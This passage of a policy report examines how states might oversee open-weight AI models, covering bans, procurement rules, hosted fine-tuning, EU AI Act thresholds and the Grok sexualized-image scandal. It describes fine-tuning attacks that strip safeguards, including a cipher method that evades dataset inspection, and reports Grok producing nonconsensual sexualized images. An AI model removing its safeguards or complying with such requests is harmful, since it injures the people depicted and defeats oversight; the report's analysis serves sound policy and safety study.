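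Mandatory licensing could also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. American courts distrust rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short deadline and bear the burden of proof, and required a prompt court ruling. An open-ended review of weights would be hard to defend under that standard.

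If officials approved a release only on condition that the developer exclude certain users, the model would not be open source by the standard definition. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that definition, rejects licenses that discriminate against any person, group or field of use. K3 already appears to fall short, because its license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Legislators who exempted "open source" models would need to specify whether they meant models that meet this definition or any model people can download.

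None of this binds Moonshot, which publishes from China. American testers could have studied the hosted version of K3 in the 11 days before the weights appeared, as independent evaluators did, but could not have delayed publication. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China doesn't want AI-assisted biological weapons either.

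### A ban on hosting

An order against hosting would be the easiest of the bans to enforce, since it would apply to fairly few companies and officials could check the public sites. It would also be very disruptive, because Hugging Face would have to remove the Chinese models, which account for about two-fifths of its downloads, and then decide what to do about the many models that others had fine-tuned from them.

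Foreign users would lose access too, because Hugging Face serves users worldwide. They could move to Alibaba's ModelScope, whose download records American officials are unlikely to obtain. Copies already downloaded would keep working.

A hosting ban would still stop much corporate use without a separate rule on use. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American service providers. Few companies could easily replace such a provider for a model as large as K3.

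### A ban on use by companies

Officials would rarely see a company break a ban on using an open-weight model, because the company can run the model on its own server and its customers see only the finished product. For example, Cursor's launch materials did not name the Chinese model that Composer 2 was built on, and the public learned of it only through outside reports. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, expects that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

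*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. In an earlier essay, Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful, and says this is why every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

One legal obstacle is that the US law on emergency economic powers does not let a president block the import of "informational materials". Courts relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights.

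Officials at the Treasury and Kratsios's office have discussed a milder measure, which would make companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post dated November 18. It was unclear at the time whether the idea was gaining support. Two House committee chairmen had already sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, Cursor's maker, as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

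Disclosure would give officials a list of users, which they now lack. The list would be most reliable for well-known companies that fear being caught in a lie. It would miss companies that don't know which models their suppliers run.

A use ban is a weak defense against attackers, for Amodei's reason. It makes more sense as a response to another fear in Washington, that China is using cheap models to make American businesses dependent. Sharma gives an example of how much acting late can cost. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, and approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. But Sharma thinks dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, since a user can retrain on an American model within months. That weakens the case for a ban now, although dependence could deepen as companies build more tools around one family of models.

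A ban would also have drawbacks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, and warns of retaliation.

### Exclusion from government purchasing

Congress has acted most firmly on the government's own use of these models, because a government can choose what it buys. The defense bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

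Two newer proposals go further, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. The Senate's draft of the next defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI). Neither was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

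The Senate draft also covers "derivative models", meaning models made from a restricted one by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Without this clause, a supplier could rename a lightly altered Kimi and sell it to the Pentagon. Investigators could often catch this by comparing weights, if the contract required the supplier to hand them over. Comparing weights would not reveal distillation, so for distilled models the Pentagon would depend on the supplier's records and fear of losing contracts.

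Such rules also influence companies they don't formally bind, though a company with no government business can ignore them. Few firms want to maintain separate products for the government and everyone else, so a software company with federal customers may drop Chinese models altogether. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect on defense contractors and regulated industries.

### Blacklisting the developer

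By June 17, an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Bessent's threats in July raised the prospect of listings again. Zhou found in mid-October that no such listing had followed the distillation accusations. In November, the Reuters story reported that officials had "stopped short" of punishing Chinese AI companies.

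Adding the labs to the Entity List would probably restrict American users less than some accounts suggest, such as SiliconANGLE's report that it would have effectively barred American companies from using the labs' models without a license. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company. On its usual terms, it would not stop someone from downloading a file that Moonshot had already published, though cautious corporate lawyers might advise against it. Treasury sanctions would go further than a listing because they can prohibit most dealings with a company, including payments for its hosted service.

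Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Published weights are a poor chokepoint, and officials never required a license for them, even under the abandoned classification 4E091. The chips and rented computing power that a developer needs for its next model are a better one. The November rule on remote access applies there, so it can slow Moonshot's next model but does not affect copies of K3.

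American developers also acted against distillation without waiting for the government. In October, Anthropic reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that new limits had cut the amount of reasoning text copiers could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, suggested that such defenses could reduce the need for immediate government action. Anthropic warned that copiers would move to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar defenses.

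### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". He reasons that people who lose legal access still want the model. Without a supervised alternative, they turn to private copies, smuggled hardware or providers in other countries, and officials can see less than before.

His evidence for this is indirect, since neither of his examples shows what happens after a state restricts weights. The first, the smuggling of Nvidia chips, shows that people will evade a control on a valuable product, but not that the control reduced visibility overall, and copying a file is different from smuggling servers. The second is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerns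 workplace rules, and the 69% includes organizations that only had suspicions.

The closest evidence is that many image models from Civitai appeared on an archive site after Civitai tightened its rules. This supports Gomes's claim about people determined to keep a particular model, but it does not show how many casual users gave up.

The argument is weaker for American companies. Suppose 100 of them used K3 through cloud providers when a ban began. Most would probably switch to another hosted model, such as Mistral's Large 4 or Beam, the 501-billion-parameter open model that the American start-up Reflection AI released in October. If five bought servers and kept using K3 in secret, officials would lose sight of them, but none would be a likely attacker. People who want to avoid supervision can already run smaller models at home, so a ban would do little to hide them either.

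Displacement to other countries is more plausible. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Governments like Malaysia's want a model they can control, and if American hosts dropped Chinese models, these governments could get them from Chinese cloud companies. Just Security argues that shutting down open development of American models would steer the world toward Chinese ones. American officials would then see less and have less influence over which models people used.

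Gomes wants safeguards in the chips that run open models, such as a way for a chip to prove what it is doing, and an international body loosely modeled on the nuclear inspectorate. He also describes a middle course, in which states restrict open weights but offer subsidized access to monitored cloud services. He expects this to keep more activity where officials can audit it, although people set on avoiding oversight would still go elsewhere. He doesn't recommend it over his own proposal, but it looks more practical for now because such on-chip controls still need years of development and older chips would lack them.

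He also argues that restriction doesn't address the real weakness, since the ten-example attack worked on a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI receives the training examples sent to that service and can reject them or close the account, which a developer can't do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model.

### Acting now or waiting

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open weights are probably unsustainable, but prefers to let this become clear over time instead of spending political capital on an immediate ban. It expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models were well aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed models would have those months to warn people, prepare and plan a response.

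Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models, like closed developers, should reduce foreseeable risks before release.

The case for waiting depends on how quickly governments can act. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. By mid-November, the American argument over K3 had lasted four months without producing a restriction on private use. Officials with six months' warning could easily fail to agree on a response in time, and a model released before they agreed would remain available. Testing could start sooner than a ban because it requires less agreement about what to prohibit.

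Uren suspects that frequent releases of highly capable open models are ending anyway. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on its own companies' most advanced weights, partly because powerful models with removable safeguards could cause trouble in China too. American companies might then lose access to future Chinese models whatever Washington decided, but would keep those they had already downloaded.

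## Overseeing companies that run or fine-tune open models for others

A business that wants to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will usually pay another company to run it. That company has an account for each customer and receives every request, so it holds much of the information that officials lost access to when Moonshot published the weights.

### Hosted inference and hosted fine-tuning

Hosted inference means running a model for customers, who send requests over the internet and usually pay by the token. Together AI, Fireworks AI and DeepInfra specialize in open models, and the large cloud providers offer them alongside closed ones. OpenRouter is a router, meaning that it gives customers one account and passes each request to one of more than 60 companies that run models.

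In a managed fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the company trains the model. The company often keeps the new weights and runs them for the customer. Customers can instead rent machines, train the model with their own software and take the weights with them.

Customers can change hosts easily, even though hosts offering the same open model differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors (Li, He and colleagues, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes software that keeps testing hosts and moves a customer's traffic from an expensive one to a much cheaper one that passes the tests. A customer could just as easily leave a host that started asking questions, so an order to a single host would achieve little.

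### How much open-model use they see

The best public data on the use of open-weight models come from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that these models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. The investor Tunguz puts the share at 69.1% in a later snapshot. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* cites a Mozilla report that the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all have open weights.

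These figures cover only one router. According to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), OpenRouter carries 1–2% of the tokens that language models process worldwide, and its customers lean toward open models. If that is roughly right, the open-model traffic visible there is about 1% of all language model use. Hosts also serve many customers directly, and no comparable public total exists for that traffic.

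Use on private hardware is even harder to measure. A person who runs a model on a graphics card at 50 tokens a second for an hour a day generates about 66 million tokens a year. The ten most popular developers of open models on OpenRouter accounted for about 34 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025. Half a million people running models at home at that rate would match that total, but the actual number of such people could be 50,000 or 5 million.

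A model's size is a better guide to how much of its use is hosted than any of these counts. Most use of the largest models probably passes through hosts or rented servers. For models that fit on a home computer, the hosted share could be almost any fraction.

### What each service can log and refuse

| Service | What the company can log | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Account, payment, billing country, time, model and host chosen, number of tokens | A customer, a model or a host |
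| Hosted inference | Account, number of tokens, every prompt and answer | A request, a customer or a model |
| Managed fine-tuning | The training examples, the original model, the computing time and the new weights | A dataset, a customer, or running the finished model |
| Rented machines | Account, chips, hours, power use and amount of network traffic | A customer |

A single company may not see a whole request. When a request comes through a router, the host may know only the router's account, so an investigator would have to match the host's records with the router's.

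Companies keep fewer records than they could. OpenRouter logs details of each request but lets customers keep their prompts out of its analytics. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can get approval to have nothing kept. Google's standard period on its cloud is 90 days. For certain powerful closed models, including some of Anthropic's, Google logs prompts and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's policy. Ansari's evidence covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not specialist hosts such as Together, Fireworks and DeepInfra, which may keep less.

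When customers send pictures to Anthropic's models on Google's cloud, Google runs its own classifier for suspected child abuse images in addition to Anthropic's filters. This practice would suit open models well, because a host can add safeguards without the developer's help. Such safeguards matter more for open models, whose developers usually have no part in running them.

A managed fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples but cannot always recognize harmful ones. In a 2024 experiment, Halawi and colleagues used a fine-tuning service to teach a closed model a cipher, then trained it to answer harmful requests written in that cipher. Each example looked harmless on its own. Tse and colleagues report that customers can also erode a model's safeguards by accident, with ordinary training data.

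The service could also test the model by sending it the same few hundred harmful requests before and after training. A customer using a cipher would pass this test, but it would catch accidental loss of safeguards and crude attempts to remove them. Crude attempts are common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

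### Twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference. Six monitor what a service is doing, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is accurate, and seven restrict use. The paper uses the same four-level scale as Ansari's earlier ratings of hardware controls.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
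| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | 15, including token counts, account identification, output filters, rate limits and suspension |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs about 2 to 3 years of integration | 2: classifying work by which parts of a model activate; proof from secure hardware of which model is running |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and development would take about 5 to 10 years | 2: mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
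| Speculative | The idea exists only as an academic concept | 1: measuring the energy used by each request |

"Currently deployable" is a modest claim. Every large vendor counts tokens to bill for them, but a regulator might not be able to trust the counts if the vendor had a reason to falsify them.

Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater then scored a random sample of seven mechanisms. The two agreed exactly on five. On the other two, signing a model's calls to outside tools and monitoring its written reasoning, the second rater was one level more cautious. Cohen's kappa measures such agreement after allowing for luck:

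κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two raters agreed on 5 of the 7 mechanisms, or 71%. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.53, which implies about 39% agreement by chance. A version of kappa that penalizes near misses less gives 0.74, the figure in the abstract. Ansari chose that version in advance, and it suits an ordered scale, but seven mechanisms are too few for either number to be precise. Using the second rater's scores would reduce the count of currently deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen, which does not change the general picture.

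The ratings depend much more on whom a mechanism has to stop. Ansari considers developers, operators, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources.

None of the safeguards is adequate against a state-level operator. Seventeen are inadequate because such an operator runs the model on its own servers and can ignore a commercial host's logs and filters. Secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits get partial credit. The credit for rate limits seems generous, since a government with its own cluster doesn't need to buy from a company that imposes them.

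Ansari's scores understate what hosts can do about fine-tuned models. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the safeguards trained into it, but not a separate filter on the host's servers. Ansari acknowledges that such filters can survive fine-tuning but doesn't count them in the scores.

A law that simply required "output filtering" would mean different things at different vendors. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers must call separately, while Anthropic enforces its own rules on its servers. For open models, a regulator would need to require the host to run the filter and keep customers from turning it off.

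### The privacy cost of reading prompts

People ask models about their illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products. Ansari argues that monitoring the content of requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. False alarms would add to the intrusion. If a host handled 50 million requests a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, its staff would have to review 5,000 innocent requests a day.

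One option is to keep records of use but no text. The OpenRouter study used only records such as the time, model, token count and billing country. Such records can show that a customer is sending an unusually large number of requests, but not what the customer wants.

A company can also keep a summary of how customers use its models. OpenRouter labels the topics of about 0.25% of prompts, taken from customers who agree to this in exchange for a discount. The software reads at most the first 1,000 characters, processes them in memory and reports only totals for each category. This protects customers well and shows officials which uses are popular. But a label such as "programming" covers both repairing software and attacking it, and OpenRouter deliberately does not link the labels to individual customers.

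A host could instead store encrypted logs for a short period, delete them automatically and open them only on a warrant naming a particular account. This would work well once the police had a suspect, but it would not help them find one, because nobody could search the logs for suspicious patterns. The logs would also still be a target for theft, even though they were encrypted.

Secure hardware might eventually let a host prove that it had filtered a request without anyone reading the request. Ansari says there is still no legal framework for requiring such proofs in a form that protects privacy. For now, the best compromise is probably to filter requests automatically as they arrive and store only those the filter flags, under seal and for a limited time. Stricter monitoring would lead some customers with sensitive data to run models themselves, an option Tse and colleagues list among the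 benefits of open weights.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) proposed that this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

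When a modifier can't learn or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission made the main test relative to the original model's compute because training on the same data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. A fixed threshold would have caught more changes to large models than to small ones.

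A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The rule does not fit hosting companies well. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, the Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. Who counts as the modifier is therefore open to dispute when the weights stay with a company that is neither the customer nor the original developer. A host that runs a model unchanged would probably have no provider duties, since the Commission treats a developer who uploads a model to another company's site as the provider. So hosts may have the fewest duties under these rules, even though they can best see how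 people use open models.

Lawyers also disagree about who is responsible for a model modified below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name, as Cursor did with Composer 2. The European Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't mention that exception and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

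The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, although a provider cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office intends to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

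### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words. A common approximation gives the compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one pass through 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight rented H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 22 minutes, at a cost of roughly $6.

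The distance to the EU threshold depends on the original model and on what the modifier knows about it.

| Case | Threshold | Multiple of the compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute known: 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 500,000 |
| Compute unknown, model poses systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 790,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 7,900 |

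In the first case, the number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, so the modifier would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer, or 5 trillion instead of 10 million. For a model without systemic risk, a modifier who doesn't know the original figure faces a threshold about 60 times lower than one who does. This is odd, but it gives modifiers a reason to find out the figure.

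Compute is a reasonable trigger for paperwork, because a company can calculate it in advance and the rule spares the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It is a poor trigger for safety checks, since the ten-example attack that Gomes describes would use far less compute than the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because teaching a model legal vocabulary can take more compute than removing its safeguards.

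The Commission calls its criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more companies to meet it as they spend more on modification. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the one-third figure is a presumption, and the Commission will judge significance case by case. Officials could therefore argue that a tiny modification with large effects made someone a provider, although the FAQ suggests that they don't expect to.

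Hacker and Holweg proposed judging modifications by kind instead, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). They count system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial. This is closer to what regulators care about, but usually only the modifier and the fine-tuning service have the information to decide whether a given fine-tuning job is minor.

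### Whether to regulate the modifiers directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what to do about downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies another developer's model. Regulators could require them to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. The argument for this is that a modifier can undo measures the law required of the original developer, who cannot predict every change others will make.

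The argument against direct regulation is mostly practical. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and their numbers are growing. Many do not know enough about the original model to assess their own changes, and compliance costs would burden small firms most. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to reduce the risks from modification, for example by limiting which modifications customers can make. They recommend imposing duties on modifiers only if those measures leave an unacceptable risk.

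This approach suits closed models better than open ones, because developers who publish a model's weights can no longer control fine-tuning through their own services.

A state could also target the purpose of a modification. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offense covering AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. Such an offense needs no compute threshold and doesn't affect a firm adapting a model for legal work. Enforcement depends on the police finding the model, and the approach works only where lawmakers can define a purpose that is never legitimate. Few dangerous uses are that clear. For example, people who defend computer systems also need models that can find weaknesses in them.

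For other risks, managed fine-tuning companies are a more practical target than their customers. They are far fewer, and they have the training examples and often the finished model. A state could require them to test models before and after fine-tuning and report serious losses of safeguards. This would catch careless customers and some malicious ones. A determined attacker could avoid the test by renting eight H100s for half an hour and fine-tuning the model independently.

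## Watching deployed products and the harm they cause

There are far more AI products than cloud companies or model developers, so a state could not stop them all by giving orders to a few firms. But products are hard to hide once they are on sale. Someone who fine-tunes a model on rented chips can keep it secret while they use it alone, but to sell it to strangers they need a web address, advertisements or a place in an app store. If they sell to hospitals or banks, their buyers answer to regulators.

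Nudification services, for example, turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. They offer the first few pictures free and ask only for an email address (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), so an official can find one and try it as a customer would.

Finding a service doesn't reveal who runs it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. Millions of these ads drew billions of views in the EU. Although the ads ran in public, the Commission thought Meta needed better ways to learn who had placed them, such as verifying advertisers.

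### Registers, regulators and test purchases

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, to register them in an EU database before selling them. Most entries will be public, but those for policing and migration will not. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for most of these uses. Providers will judge for themselves whether their product is high-risk. Entries do not have to name the underlying model, so an official who learned that a particular model was dangerous could not use the database to find the products built on it.

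Regulators of particular industries often know more, because they already supervise the seller or the buyer. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI and publishes a list of them. A maker without this authorization could not openly sell to hospitals. An American lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, whatever software it used to decide, so a regulator can start with a complaint and trace it back to the software.

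Hiring tools have been harder to monitor. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. Most of the others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it gives companies wide discretion over whether their tool counts. Officials learn little from such a disclosure rule when they can't distinguish an exempt company from one that is hiding something.

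Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can buy a sample under a false identity and take it apart. For an AI service, a test purchase means opening an account and typing in requests. This is cheap and needs no cooperation from the company, but it only shows what the product did that day. Some tests are also illegal, since nobody may normally generate child sexual abuse images, even to find out whether a model will produce them. Britain proposed in late 2025 to let authorized testers run such tests.

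Labeling duties are meant to help people recognize AI output. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), providers of generative systems that were on the EU market before August have had to mark their output in a machine-readable way since December 2, 2026. Violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty should work for companies that run their own service, but it will do little about people who run downloaded weights.

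### App stores and domain names

Apple and Google run the app stores that most phones use, so a request to them can affect most phone users in a country at once. In February 2025 DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores at the request of the privacy regulator, which objected to its handling of personal data. This stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's website still worked. The app returned in April.

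The European Commission is taking a similar approach to nudification apps by questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

Websites are harder to remove. EU consumer authorities can order a registry to delete a domain name, but the owner can buy another for a few dollars and tell customers where to go. Officials can have internet providers block a site within the country, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network. Cutting off a site's income or the services it depends on can do more. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos in 2023, closed in 2025 after a provider withdrew an essential service.

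### Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to undress women and children in photographs. On December 31, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

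Outsiders could measure the problem because Grok answered in public. The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked some by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that there were just over 3 million sexualized images, including those of men and children and of anyone in underwear or swimwear.

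The center's sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which it scaled up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents the estimate as a minimum, which the sample does not support, although even the low end of the range is appalling.

X acted within days, before any regulator had finished an investigation. The British regulator Ofcom contacted the company on January 5. On January 8, X limited image generation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On January 14, it said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

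Asian governments applied the most direct pressure by blocking Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, January 12, 2026), and the Philippines followed. Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks by January 26 (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026). Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X gave what an official called a written commitment to concrete steps (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). SpaceDaily reports that xAI also promised the Philippines a version without pornographic content. The governments got these promises within three weeks, but then had to check whether xAI kept them.

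California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. It demanded that the company stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images and child abuse material, and confirm its steps within five days. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026), the announcement of the letter, describes the evidence almost entirely through news reports and an outside analysis of 20,000 images, so the state knew little at that stage beyond what was already public.

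#### What the private version still did

X's restrictions applied to Grok's public account, but Grok's own app and website still let users generate sexual images in private, where nobody outside the company could count them.

Nine Reuters reporters ran what amounted to a test purchase of Grok, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but with so few requests the drop could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so better safeguards were possible. The nonprofit AI Forensics found that Grok still produced sexualized images after January 14, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's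 Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026).

British law had a similar gap. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what search services return. An image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the images but could not investigate standalone Grok for making illegal ones. From February 6, creating or requesting such an image was a crime in Britain, but the law applied to the user, and the police would first have to learn of a private request.

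Ofcom used its power to demand records from X, sending binding information requests the week after it opened its case on January 12. A company must carry out a risk assessment under the Act but has to submit it only if Ofcom formally asks, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Nine months later the case was still open and Ofcom had issued no provisional finding against X, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then Ofcom had noticed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, and X had fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. It expected to publish another update before the end of the year.

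#### The slower cases

The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, and X also had to send a special report before launching any feature with a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* (2026)).

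Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X seems to have decided for itself that the chatbot was outside their scope, so the reports meant to warn the Commission left out the feature that caused the harm. The Commission had not ruled by December 3. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't act firmly in a case this clear, it will struggle with contested harms such as disinformation.

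A private lawsuit produced a binding order sooner. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that combats online sexual abuse, sued after concluding that regulators were too slow (Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). On March 26, an Amsterdam court barred Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok while Grok could still do this. The companies had to explain in writing how they had complied or pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. At the hearing, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for malicious users' actions (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026)). Offlimits (2026) says the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in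 a photograph lives. This is the winning side's reading, but xAI would find it hard to obey the order any other way.

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law (BNN Bloomberg, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The investigation concluded that they had launched the tool without adequate protections or a proper assessment of its risks (Junet, *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*, 2026). The next day, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence than the Reuters test, because old images can stay up after a company stops making new ones.

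Within about two weeks, the authorities got X to fix what the public could see. The private service was harder to change, because hardly anyone outside xAI could tell what it was doing without testing it.

#### The ban of December 2026

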